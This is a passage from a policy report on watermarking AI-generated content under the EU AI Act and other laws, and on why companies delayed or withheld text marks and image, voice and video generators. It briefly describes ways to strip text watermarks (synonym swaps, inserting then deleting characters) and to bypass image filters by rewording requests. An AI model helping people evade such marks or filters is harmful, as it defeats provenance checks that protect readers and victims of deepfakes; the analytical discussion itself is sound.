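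The Code does little to stop people from removing the mark. Signatories must normally prohibit users from removing metadata, but those that release a system or model under an open-source licence only have to say in the documentation that users should keep it. The Code also relaxes the rules for protecting the signing key when a system runs on a user's own computer, where the key cannot always be kept secret. A student who runs a downloaded model at home for her own essay is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal use, and she can choose software that adds no watermark.

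### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. By 18 November, the European Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In June, OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) backed the Code while asking for flexibility about the limits of current techniques.

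Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. The Commission lists only those who signed, so their absence does not show that they refused to sign. A company can also comply without signing, as Apple may be trying to do by using SynthID on images. Under the Guidelines, a company that has not signed the Code should compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and can expect more questions from the authorities.

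### A mark that weakens after light editing

The Commission also paid for an independent study of text marking, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), completed in January, before the Code was final. It compares five methods: watermarks, structural marking (which Puccetti treats separately from watermarks), metadata, logs, and classifiers that need no mark. Puccetti judges them by the four criteria in Article 50(2) and a fifth, accessibility, which comes from Article 50(5). Accessibility means that people can easily check a text and understand the result.

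Puccetti finds that the methods come close to meeting each criterion individually, but none meets them all. All of them can be accessible, but they can be interoperable only if the companies agree on how. The main conflict is between robustness and reliability, which in this study includes resistance to forgery. If a watermark survives editing, a forger can change the text and the watermark will remain, while signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to delete. Using both helps only partly, because a forger can delete the metadata and edit the watermarked text.

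Neither the Act nor the Code sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate. Under the Code, a mark should withstand ordinary changes, including word substitution, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back, "to the extent technically feasible". Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test their marks against their own benchmarks. The only figure for text is the 200-token limit, which determines which texts need a watermark.

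Whether a mark like textGrain passes is therefore a matter of judgement. In OpenAI's tests, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms noticeably weakened detection, and replacing up to a quarter hid the mark in most passages. Swapping words is one of the changes on the Code's list, and a mark that is usually hidden by replacing up to a quarter of the words is hard to call "robust" in the ordinary sense.

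A regulator could also point to stronger designs. In tests by Milis and colleagues, a Gumbel-max mark with one key almost always survived changes to a tenth of the text. The two sets of tests used different texts and kinds of edits, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest a more robust mark is feasible. OpenAI could reply that plain Gumbel-max gives every user the same answer to the same prompt, which is a serious defect in a chatbot. Article 50(2) lets providers consider cost and the limits of each type of content but does not mention variety in the answers, so it is unclear how much weight this reply would carry.

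For now, a watermark of this kind probably meets the standard. The Code explicitly accepts lower reliability for ordinary text. Milis and colleagues found that rephrasing removed most marks from every design they tested, so no available method would satisfy a strict reading. This could change even if the Act is not amended, because providers must keep up with the state of the art, and a design that is both robust and varied could become common.

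### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in this content that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool.

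China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Services such as chatbots, voice cloning and face swapping must add a label that users can see or hear, which a chatbot can show beside the text. Providers must also record in the file's metadata that the content is AI-generated. The Measures encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them.

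India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026 to cover realistic synthetic audio, images and video, but not plain text. Services that let people create such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar record of its origin.

| Rules | Must the provider mark text? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, with a machine-readable mark | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
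| California | No | $5,000 per violation, counted again each day |
| China | Yes, with a visible label, plus metadata in files | Set by other Chinese laws |
| India | No | Possible loss of legal protection for users' content |

A violation that lasts a year would cost a provider about $1.8 million in California, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU. China's visible label for text avoids the problem of entropy because it works on an answer of any length, including one with no choice of words. However, the label is lost when a user copies only the answer.

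## Why companies delayed, limited or adopted text watermarks

OpenAI had a working text watermark about three years before European law required one, but left it switched off. Google marked text from its Gemini chatbot before any law required it, while Anthropic and OpenAI began only after Article 50 of the AI Act took effect. The companies acted differently largely because they had different expectations of what customers would do if their text became recognisable as AI-generated.

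### OpenAI's unused watermark

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Scott Aaronson says he worked out the Gumbel-max rule at OpenAI in autumn 2022 and a colleague, Hendrik Kirchner, built and tested it. OpenAI surveyed people about the idea in April 2023, and the software developer Willison (2024) quotes the Wall Street Journal on the results. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69 percent expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't. The worldwide survey is probably the one of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI (2024) mentions in a case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit group.

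The two results do not conflict. Teachers and newspaper readers benefit when AI text is recognisable, but the person who used ChatGPT to write it bears the risk. Someone can want detection in general and still prefer a chatbot that doesn't watermark its text for their own work.

The Wall Street Journal made OpenAI's text watermark project public in August 2024. Staff had debated it for about two years, and the watermark had been ready for about one. Releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", one person told the paper. Employees were torn between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users, according to an extract on the website OODA Loop. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that they also discussed giving the detector to teachers, or to outside companies that help schools find plagiarism. At a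 meeting in early June 2024 they decided to look at less controversial alternatives. They also wanted a plan by autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, because without one OpenAI risked its "credibility as responsible actors".

OpenAI confirmed the watermark's existence on 4 August 2024 and gave three reasons for caution. People could easily evade the mark, it could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid, and even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags across a large volume of text. In Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool*, a spokesperson called the method "technically promising" and said the company's slow approach was necessary.

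One evasion OpenAI described needs no other software. A student asks ChatGPT to put a special character between every word and the next, then deletes the characters. This makes every window of text different from the one used during generation, so the watermark match disappears throughout the essay.

### How well the stated reasons explain the delay

People could evade the watermark, but that does not explain the decision well. OpenAI began attaching content credentials to its images in early 2024, although its own case study says that even unsophisticated people can remove this metadata by taking a screenshot. In 2026 it also released a text watermark that light editing weakens.

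How much evasion matters depends on how many people bother to do it. Willison argues that a determined cheat can use a model that adds no mark. Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) quotes Aaronson's reply to this kind of objection: most academic cheats are "pretty low effort, otherwise they'd do the work". Suppose 100 students plan to hand in ChatGPT essays of about 300 words, but 20 switch to an unmarked model and another 20 disguise the text. A detector that finds 95 percent of the remaining marks would still catch 57 students. The detector would be useless against a spammer who automates the disguise.

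The harm to non-native speakers is a stronger reason, because translating or polishing their work with ChatGPT would leave a real watermark that a teacher could misread. The total number of false positives best explains why OpenAI treated text and images differently. A signed credential cannot appear on a file by chance, so OpenAI could add credentials to millions of pictures without causing any false accusations.

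Aaronson writes instead that OpenAI's leadership worried mostly that customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a competitor. In an earlier talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, he listed this as one of several worries. He did not make the decision, and he wanted the company to use his method, so he is not a neutral witness. But OpenAI's own survey supports his account, because it asked users about a rival that does not watermark. The company would have had little reason to include that detail unless it was worried about losing users.

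### Three ways to roll out a mark

Google was the first large company to mark text. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented the text version of SynthID on 14 May 2024, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. In October 2025 Google was still the only company with a text watermark in use, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the incentives of AI companies, users and others.

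Google may have lost few users by watermarking text early, because it gave almost nobody a detector. A student who used Gemini had little reason to switch if her university could not check for the watermark. Aaronson calls Google's decision to watermark admirable but says the limited access to the detector made it of limited use to his academic colleagues, who kept asking him how to check students' work.

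Anthropic went furthest, marking text from every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026, worldwide. Customers cannot turn the mark off on any subscription or business plan. Anthropic says it marks text to comply with the AI Act, and does so worldwide because it does not yet have a "durable way to scope it by region". It promised to keep evaluating other approaches. Its help page, updated after the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November, still describes worldwide marking and now covers many older models.

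Anthropic does not explain why regional marking is hard to sustain. One reason is probably that the Act can apply to output used in the EU even when the provider is elsewhere. For example, an American company may build a customer-service chatbot on Claude and then find that a third of its users are in Italy.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI said it was working to extend its marks to text. On 5 October it announced textGrain, which is on by default only for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU and optional in the API everywhere. The Indian Express reports that the rollout covers all plans and will take a few weeks. OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and says opinions on its benefits are still developing. It presents the phased approach as a response to both the law and those limitations.

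OpenAI's decision shows that a company can mark text by region in its own apps, because it has some idea of where each user lives. In the API, OpenAI leaves the choice to developers, who are better placed to know where the text will end up but may forget to turn the watermark on. Anthropic's customers cannot make that mistake, but their text is watermarked even if it never reaches Europe.

### Why no company wanted to mark first

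"Every company is leery of doing this unilaterally", Aaronson told Axios in January 2025. The argument behind this remark runs as follows.

1. Some users do not want anyone to be able to recognise their text as AI output.
2. Models of similar quality that add no mark are available, and switching is easy.
3. A company that marks alone therefore loses some users to its rivals, while teachers, readers and others who pay it nothing get most of the benefit.
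4. So each company waits for the others.

*Position* adds that users can run open models on their own computers. By the same logic, a company with almost no competition could watermark its text and lose few customers.

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives work. Two companies, Alpha and Beta, each earn 100 a year when neither marks its text. A company that marks its text gains goodwill worth 3, for instance because schools and governments prefer to buy from it. If only one company marks its text, it loses customers worth 5 to the other. That loss is far below the nearly 30 percent in OpenAI's survey because people who use a product less do not necessarily leave it. The table gives Alpha's earnings first and Beta's second.

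| | Beta marks | Beta does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha marks | 103, 103 | 98, 105 |
| Alpha does not mark | 105, 103 − 5 = 98 | 100, 100 |

If Beta does not mark, Alpha earns 100 by not marking and 98 by marking. If Beta marks, Alpha earns 105 by not marking and 103 by marking. Alpha therefore earns more by not marking, whatever Beta does, and the same is true for Beta. As a result, neither marks and each earns 100, although each would earn 103 if both marked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, which is a type of collective-action problem.

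If a law covers both companies and fines either one for not marking its text, a fine of 3 is about right in this example. The AI Act's fines can reach 3 percent of a large company's turnover.

| | Beta marks | Beta does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha marks | 103, 103 | 98, 102 |
| Alpha does not mark | 102, 98 | 97, 97 |

Marking now pays 103 instead of 102 if Beta marks, and 98 instead of 97 if it does not. Both companies mark, and both earn more than they did before the law. In general, with g for goodwill, f for the fine and s for the value of the customers who would switch, a company marks when

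g + f > s

The margin in the example is small. If customers worth 10 would switch, one fine of 3 would not be enough, and the law would need something else, such as repeated fines or business customers who refuse to buy from a company that breaks it.

Aaronson had hoped California would pass a law of this kind, before the state limited its rule to images, audio and video. The EU's rule covered text, but only for systems offered or used in the EU. Elsewhere f is zero, so the first table still applies. As the tables predict, OpenAI marks text by default where it could be fined and makes the mark optional elsewhere. Anthropic's worldwide mark fits the tables only if Anthropic expects few customers to leave, or if running two versions of Claude would cost it more than losing the customers who would leave.

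The tables also rest on the assumption that customers value marked text as much as unmarked text, which may be wrong. The Decoder suggests that a reliable detector could hurt OpenAI's business if people value text less once they know AI wrote it. It mentions one study of private messages that supports this and another in which people preferred human advice even when the AI's text was better. If this effect lowered each company's earnings by 4, each would earn 99 when both marked their text, less than the 100 each earned when neither did. A law requiring marks would then benefit teachers and readers but reduce the companies' earnings, so the companies would have no common interest in asking for it.

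### Claude's customers in August 2026

Anthropic's watermark announcement in the second week of August 2026 was the first good opportunity to see whether users would leave, because the company offered no opt-out and its main chatbot competitors had not announced a comparable change. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* that Business Insider interviewed four people who said they had cancelled Claude and found dozens of posts on X by others who said the same.

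Three users' concerns support the claim that some users dislike being identifiable. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, feared trouble in academic and professional settings with strict rules on AI, even if Claude had only translated his text or corrected its citations. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a Czech freelance developer, worried that a mark in code he delivered could raise questions about authorship or trigger penalty clauses in his contracts. Richard Echols, an AI consultant in the American state of Georgia, did not want marks in business documents based on his own material.

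They could also switch to other tools. Villarroya was moving to the coding tool Cursor and to Grok, the xAI chatbot for which Hamamoto had found no documented text watermark. Rajtmajer had started looking at Chinese providers. According to Information Age, analysts at the research firm Gartner expected a similar shift inside companies, where watermarks may lead employees to use AI tools their employer has not approved.

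The watermark was not always the only reason. Stevan Bogosavljević, a software engineer from Montenegro, had cancelled in July, before the announcement, because he thought the service had got worse and rivals had improved. The watermark only confirmed his decision. Another engineer, Santiago Rivera Martínez, said the watermark had added to his existing worry about building all his work on one company's software.

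Other people threatened to leave or planned to use Claude for less. In *RIP Claude*, Rands (2026), a blogger who wrote the management book *Managing Humans*, was "furious" that the mark could end up in prose he had written himself and had asked Claude only to proofread. On 13 August he was looking for a replacement for Claude for all his writing-related work and "getting in the mindset to cancel" his subscription. He did not mind marks on the programs Claude wrote for him, because he did not claim to have written them. He is a good example of the 30 percent in OpenAI's survey. He might pay Anthropic nothing within a month, or pay the same as before and use Claude only for code.

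Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no upward trend in cancellations since the announcement. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, concluded that the interviews did not show a general migration from Claude.

Many users answered the same question in the 2023 survey, but the situation was hypothetical and they did not have to act on their answers. The interviews and posts describe decisions that people say they took, and some interviewees showed Business Insider proof that they had cancelled. However, angry customers are more likely to post than satisfied ones, and nobody knows how many subscribers saw the news and did nothing. Anthropic has the complete figures, but it gave no numbers and has a commercial reason to play down any loss.

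Anthropic's statement can be true even if dozens of people did cancel over the watermark. A service with 100,000 subscribers that lost 5 percent of them in an ordinary month would have nearly 1,200 cancellations a week, and 50 more would be hard to tell from normal variation. If 5 percent of all subscribers had left over the watermark in one week, cancellations would have risen to more than five times the usual number. If Anthropic's statement is true, no loss on that scale happened in the first few days.

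Those days were too early to show a slower loss of customers. Some people would wait until their subscription ran out, and a company might reconsider only when its contract came up for renewal. The mark also applied at first only to newly launched models, so subscribers could avoid it for a while by staying with an older one. There seems to be no later public count of cancellations. Anthropic has since extended the mark to older models worldwide instead of limiting it to Europe. This is weak evidence that it was not losing many customers over the watermark, since such losses would have given it a strong reason to find a regional solution, though it may simply have found none.

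Business Standard also collected posts from people who welcomed the mark, including one who thought it would help AI companies keep low-quality AI text out of their training data. Aadit Sheth, who runs a communications company, argued that an audience should be able to tell whether a text reflects a person's own thinking. Several commenters under Rands' post saw no downside, though one feared that Anthropic was giving up its lead over OpenAI. None of the supporters said they had subscribed to Claude because of the watermark. If that is typical, the goodwill from marking text comes mostly from people who do not pay for the text, as the first-mover argument assumes.

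### Why images came first

OpenAI put credentials on its images more than two and a half years before it marked any text by default. Google watermarked images in August 2023 and text nine months later. No law required either company to do this, so the first-mover argument seems to have mattered much less for images.

OpenAI says it put images, audio and video ahead of text because they carry more risk. Its case study lists visual misinformation, sexual images of minors and hateful pictures among the dangers of its DALL·E image generators. Governments also gave these media priority. In July 2023 OpenAI and other companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House to help users recognise AI-generated "audio or visual content", but the commitments did not cover text.

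OpenAI also had a commercial motive for marking images, according to the case study. One of its trust and safety team's goals was to match or exceed what industry partners had promised, and so to further the company's "position as a leader in ethical deployment of AI". Once several rivals have promised to mark images, a company that doesn't do so stands out. Competition therefore pushed companies towards marking images, whereas it discouraged them from marking text.

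Customers' reasons for using the tools probably matter as well. Someone who makes a birthday card with DALL·E seldom needs to pass the picture off as her own drawing, but a student with an essay, a marketer with a blog post or a freelancer with a report often wants credit for the words. In the example, s is therefore smaller for images. If the customers who would switch are worth only 1 and goodwill is worth 3, a company gains by marking even when its rival does not and no law requires it. Professional illustrators are an exception, since many of their clients want to know whether they are paying for a person's work.

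OpenAI was cautious about images too, because a weak mark can harm a company's reputation instead of improving it. Its case study describes a "significant risk" that politicians, journalists or the public would trust a method more than it deserved. In October 2023 the company therefore announced a classifier before it adopted either credentials or watermarks. In early tests the classifier recognised unaltered DALL·E images with more than 99 percent accuracy, and its accuracy stayed above 95 percent after common edits such as cropping. OpenAI controlled who could use it, because people had relied on its failed text classifier for serious decisions despite the published warnings.

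A company risks its reputation whether or not it watermarks text. If it holds back a working watermark, as OpenAI did, critics can say it is protecting cheats to keep them as customers. If it uses one, people who used AI honestly may blame it when a teacher or client draws the wrong conclusion. The EU's rule gives companies an answer to the second complaint, and both Anthropic and OpenAI cited it when they announced their watermarks. Rands, who has dealt with EU regulation and could guess what pressure Anthropic was under, still called its announcement "tone-deaf" and "clumsy".

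## Why companies held back voice, image and video generators

Between 2022 and 2024, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft each announced an image, voice or video generator but gave access to only a few people or to nobody outside the company. All four cited possible misuse. Other companies released similar tools in the same years, so one can measure how long each refusal kept a capability from the public.

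### Pictures from a written request

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022 and at first opened it only to 200 vetted artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). OpenAI planned to add more users as it learned how people used and misused the system. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, and its rules banned violent, adult and political images. Each picture also had the removable visible mark described earlier.

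Early results from DALL·E 2 looked good. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made over 3 million images by 18 May. Automatic checks flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the images that people downloaded or shared, and human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those flags as violations. Even if people had downloaded every image, that would be at most about 1,500 flags and 450 violations. But OpenAI had chosen these users for their trustworthiness and asked them not to share realistic pictures with faces, so the figures are weak evidence of what the general public would have done.

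OpenAI then admitted up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. On 20 July it announced that it would invite a million people within weeks. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) attributes the change to better safeguards, which included rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces and requests for pictures of public figures. On 28 September the company dropped the waiting list, again citing improved filters.

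Competition may also have hurried OpenAI. Midjourney, a rival image generator, opened to the public in mid-July, about a week before OpenAI invited a million people to use DALL·E 2, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API*. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI DALL-E puts the art in artificial intelligence* had reported in April that OpenAI planned a summer launch. Competition therefore cannot explain the decision to open DALL·E 2, but it may explain why the number of users grew so suddenly.

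Google was stricter with Imagen, the image generator it announced on 23 May 2022. In Google's tests, people preferred its pictures to those of DALL·E 2. Google published a paper and samples but no code, and no public demonstration where people could write their own prompts. Google Research's *Imagen* gives misuse and the model's own faults as reasons. Part of the training data came from LAION-400M, a collection scraped from the web that contains pornography and racist slurs. Imagen also tended to give people lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes, and its pictures of people were less convincing than its others.

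Google said it would not release Imagen to the public without further safeguards. It did not list a watermark among them, although it had commissioned one for Imagen's pictures. It also held back a video version. Ho's *Imagen Video* reports that Google had filtered prompts and outputs in internal trials but still found social biases hard to detect. Some Google Cloud customers got access to Imagen in the SynthID trial of August 2023, 15 months after Google announced the model. Anyone can now make pictures with Google's Gemini.

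### Stable Diffusion's open release

The startup Stability AI instead gave its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to just over a thousand researchers in August 2022. Someone leaked the model before the public release, and users of the forum 4chan made nude pictures of celebrities with it, according to ActuIA. OpenAI's testers could not have leaked DALL·E 2 this way, because they used it on OpenAI's computers and never had a copy.

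Stability AI published the code and weights on 22 August. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) notes that the model ran on most recent consumer hardware. The licence made users responsible for legal and ethical use. The software came with a safety classifier that blocked unwanted pictures, but users could adjust it or switch it off, and they could also disable the watermarking step.

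Stability AI released the model to give developers access to it. In a statement to the US Congress, Stability AI (2023) said that open releases let developers freely use and adapt a model to build new applications. That freedom also creates the risk, since a developer who can adapt the model to a new artistic style can also adapt it to produce the pictures that the classifier blocked.

### Voices copied from a short recording

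ElevenLabs released a voice-cloning tool before Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft announced the systems they withheld. In January 2023 the tool was free to use and could copy a voice from a one-minute recording. By the end of that month, 4chan users had faked recordings of the actor Emma Watson reading from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and President Biden announcing that American troops were going to Ukraine, as PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reported.

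ElevenLabs responded within days by limiting voice cloning to paying customers, promising a public tool for checking whether a clip came from its system, and banning accounts that made harmful content. The company said it could already trace every clip to a user. It admitted that a paywall would not always prevent abuse but expected people to be more careful when they were less anonymous.

On 16 June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a voice from two seconds of audio and read text aloud in six languages. Meta AI's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) cites "the potential risks of misuse" as the reason for keeping the model and its code private. Meta published a paper and audio samples, and described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's speech from real recordings. It did not propose a watermark, though its researchers presented one, AudioSeal, the following year.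 The Stack contrasted the decision with Meta's release of its LLaMA language models to researchers a few months earlier.

Withholding the code achieved little, because the paper described the method. By 19 June, three days later, an outside version was on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Speechify's *Voicebox*. Withholding the trained model was a bigger obstacle, because anyone who used the outside code would still have had to train a model, and Meta had trained its own on more than 50,000 hours of recorded speech.

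OpenAI's Voice Engine could copy a person's voice from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI had developed the model in late 2022 and was already using it for ChatGPT's preset voices when it showed the cloning feature on 29 March 2024. OpenAI withheld only the cloning feature from the public. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) gives the risk of misuse as the reason and mentions that 2024 was an election year.

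A few partner organisations could use the cloning feature if they got the speaker's explicit consent, told listeners that the voice was AI-made, and did not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used it. Before any wide release, it wanted a way to check that the speaker had knowingly agreed, and a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

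Microsoft gave almost the same reason for withholding VALL-E 2 in 2024. It said the model matched human speech on two standard test collections and could be misused to impersonate someone or fool a voice identification system. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* calls for a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a program to detect the synthetic speech, but does not mention a watermark. In July 2026, *VALL-E Family* still stated that Microsoft had no plans to put VALL-E 2 in a product or widen access to it.

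### Sora, from preview to closure

OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024 and released it to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December (Crouse, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora*). In the meantime, outside experts tested how it could be misused. OpenAI also planned content credentials, a filter for written requests and a classifier to recognise Sora's videos. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* lists the misuse of people's likenesses and misleading or explicit videos among the risks.

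Those risks became more serious after September 2025, when OpenAI launched the more realistic Sora 2 with a social app in which people could put themselves and their friends into videos. Users downloaded the app more than a million times in a week and a half. It was supposed to block videos of public figures who had not agreed to appear, but users easily got around the block, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. The daughters of Martin Luther King Jr. and of the actor Robin Williams publicly asked people to stop making videos of their fathers.

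OpenAI tightened Sora's rules on public figures only after protests from family estates and an actors' union, as Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported. Sora's videos already had visible marks and content credentials, but neither prevented this harm. Viewers could learn from a label that Martin Luther King Jr. never said the words in a clip, but his daughter objected to the clip being made at all.

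On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app shut down on 26 April and the API on 24 September. The public announcement gave no reason. Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the closure would free resources for the next generation of models, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it.

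Cost was the main reason for the closure, but the safety limits probably contributed. MacRumors judged that the limits had reduced interest in the app. Downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, though the limits may not explain most of that drop, since novelty fades anyway. Users spent an estimated $2.1 million in the app over its lifetime. The closure also ended a deal under which Disney had offered to invest $1 billion and license its characters.

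In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* described the closure of Sora as a cut to "side projects" that used too many servers. Google and xAI continued working on video at the time. The article also reported that OpenAI wanted to revive the model, which suggests that the closure was not due to a safety problem the company would first have to solve.

### Grok's limits in January 2026

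Elon Musk's xAI built an image editor into its chatbot Grok, which people can use on the social network X. In the first weeks of 2026, users uploaded photographs of women, and sometimes children, and asked Grok to undress them. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 images an hour that undressed people or were sexually suggestive, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*.

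xAI narrowed access in two steps. It first stopped free users from requesting edits in public replies to Grok. Thubron (2026), in *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people*, explains that they could still edit images on the desktop site, by a long press in the X app, or in Grok's own app. On 14 January the company announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, and that only paying subscribers could create or edit images through that account. X would also block requests for pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where such images are illegal.

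xAI cited accountability and law as its reasons. It said paying users are easier to identify, and Musk wrote that Grok follows the laws of each country. xAI was also under pressure from regulators. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok that week, and California announced an investigation on the day of the second change. The British regulator Ofcom was already investigating X and could fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

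Despite the new limits, reporters at The Verge found that they could still undress pictures of real women from Britain with free accounts, often just by rewording the request. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-made content still on the platform.

In July, xAI sued a man, alleging that he had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Musk had written in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. In November, several people sued over naked images that they say Grok made from photographs of them as children.

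The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November, accusing them of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Oregon also argues that offering the tool with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. If the courts accept this, a company could be liable in Oregon for releasing a generator too early, regardless of what it had promised about safeguards. Neither case has been decided.

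### The case for withholding

The argument for keeping a generator from the public has four premises:

1. People could do serious harm with the tool.
2. Marks and filters cannot contain that harm.
3. Other developers will not soon offer the same thing.
4. The developer, or society, uses the delay to prepare.

Grok and ElevenLabs leave little doubt that image and voice tools can do serious harm. Sony AI's *Not My Voice*, a study of incidents with speech generators, found five recurring patterns: cloned voice actors, consumer fraud, false emergency calls that send armed police to someone's home, imitations of the dead and fake recordings of politicians. The case for holding back Imagen was weaker. A generator that draws most engineers as men does real harm, but Google could have reduced this bias without withholding the model. OpenAI tried to do so by changing how DALL·E 2 handled requests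 that did not specify race or gender.

Whether watermarks and filters can contain the harm depends on the kind of harm. A watermark helps when the harm comes from people believing a fake and someone checks it in time. It can help a newspaper with a suspicious photograph, but not a parent who hears a child's cloned voice on the phone begging for money. Nor does it help a woman whose neighbours are sharing a fake nude picture of her, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake.

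Filters can prevent such pictures if the model runs on the company's computers. DALL·E 2 rejected uploads with realistic faces in July 2022, three and a half years before xAI limited Grok, and xAI could have done the same. But filters are imperfect, as the reworded requests to Grok showed, and a company can loosen them to attract users. According to the policy that Willison quotes, OpenAI's later image generator, built into GPT-4o, let people make pictures of adult public figures unless those figures opted out. ChatGPT Images has since replaced that generator and reached version 2.5 in September 2026.

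Nobody can enforce a filter on a downloaded model, so the case for withholding open weights is stronger than the case for withholding a hosted service. Google and Meta could have kept their models on their own computers and offered a limited service, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2. Neither company explained in its announcements why it ruled this out.

The table gives the time from when a company showed its generator to when the public could use a comparable one from another developer.

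| Generator | Shown | Comparable public tool | Delay | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 6 April 2022 | Midjourney, mid-July 2022; Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 3 to 4½ months | Replaced by ChatGPT Images |
| Imagen | 23 May 2022 | The same two | 2 to 3 months | Google's image tools are public and watermarked |
| Voicebox | 16 June 2023 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | None | Unclear |
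| Voice Engine | 29 March 2024 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | None | Preset voices public; cloning unclear |
| VALL-E 2 | 2024 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | None | No public access as of July |
| Sora | February 2024 | Sora itself, 9 December 2024, at the latest | At most 10 months | Closed; revival reported |

Some of these tools are only loosely comparable. ElevenLabs needed a minute of speech in 2023, while Voice Engine needed 15 seconds and Voicebox two seconds. A tool that needs only a few seconds puts more people at risk, because many people who have never recorded a full minute of clear speech in public have left a voicemail greeting. Google's raters preferred Imagen to DALL·E 2, and the first public rivals may have been weaker than either. The true delays may therefore be somewhat longer than those in the table, but no company kept the basic ability to make pictures or copy voices from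 the public for even a year.

Rivals' releases also made the refusals less effective. Once people could download Stable Diffusion and switch off its classifier, OpenAI's waiting list no longer protected celebrities from fake nude pictures. It only limited who could make them with OpenAI's own model, which matters to OpenAI's reputation, and perhaps to its conscience, but much less to the celebrities. None of the companies named reputation as its reason, but OpenAI limited Sora only after protests, which suggests that reputation played a part in that decision.

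A simple sum shows what this means for the argument. Let T be the number of months before a comparable tool appears, h the monthly harm that only the withheld tool would make possible, b the monthly benefit that people lose by not having it, and P the value of what the developer and others do to prepare. The value of withholding is roughly

T · (h − b) + P

The benefit b is greater than zero. Doctors in OpenAI's trial used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using a video she had recorded for a school project. For voice cloning after January 2023, T is close to zero, apart from the danger to people with only a few seconds of recorded speech, so the argument depends almost entirely on P.

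Google has the strongest case that it used the delay to prepare, because Imagen's first customers got SynthID with it. But Google adds the watermark to finished pictures, so it could have developed SynthID while offering a limited service instead of withholding Imagen. OpenAI likewise used the months before Sora's release to test the model and add credentials. Those precautions did not stop users from later making the videos of King with a more capable version of Sora and a new app.

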